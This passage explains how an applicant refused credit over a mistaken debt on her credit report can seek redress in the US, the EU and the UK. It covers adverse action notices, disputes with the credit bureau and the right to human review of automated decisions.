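In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant because of a debt listed on her credit report by mistake might give "delinquent credit obligations" as the main reason in its notice. This tells her where to look, but it may not identify the debt. She orders her credit report, finds the debt and disputes it with the bureau. Once the bureau deletes it, she can apply again and the model will approve her. She may get her loan without anyone at the lender considering her case, though the correction could take a month or more. A lender may choose to reconsider her sooner, and many would have good reason to, since they lose an expected profit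 by refusing her.

If an officer had looked carefully at her file and refused her because of the same debt, she could still demand a review in the EU, because the assessment involved automated processing. In the UK she would probably lose her right to human intervention under the new provisions, and would have to rely on the lender's complaints process and on correcting the file. Her rights in the US would not change.

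If the debt is hers, a lender in any of the three places can refuse her at 35%. The European and British lenders would have to hear her out first if she asked, but they would not have to lend to her.
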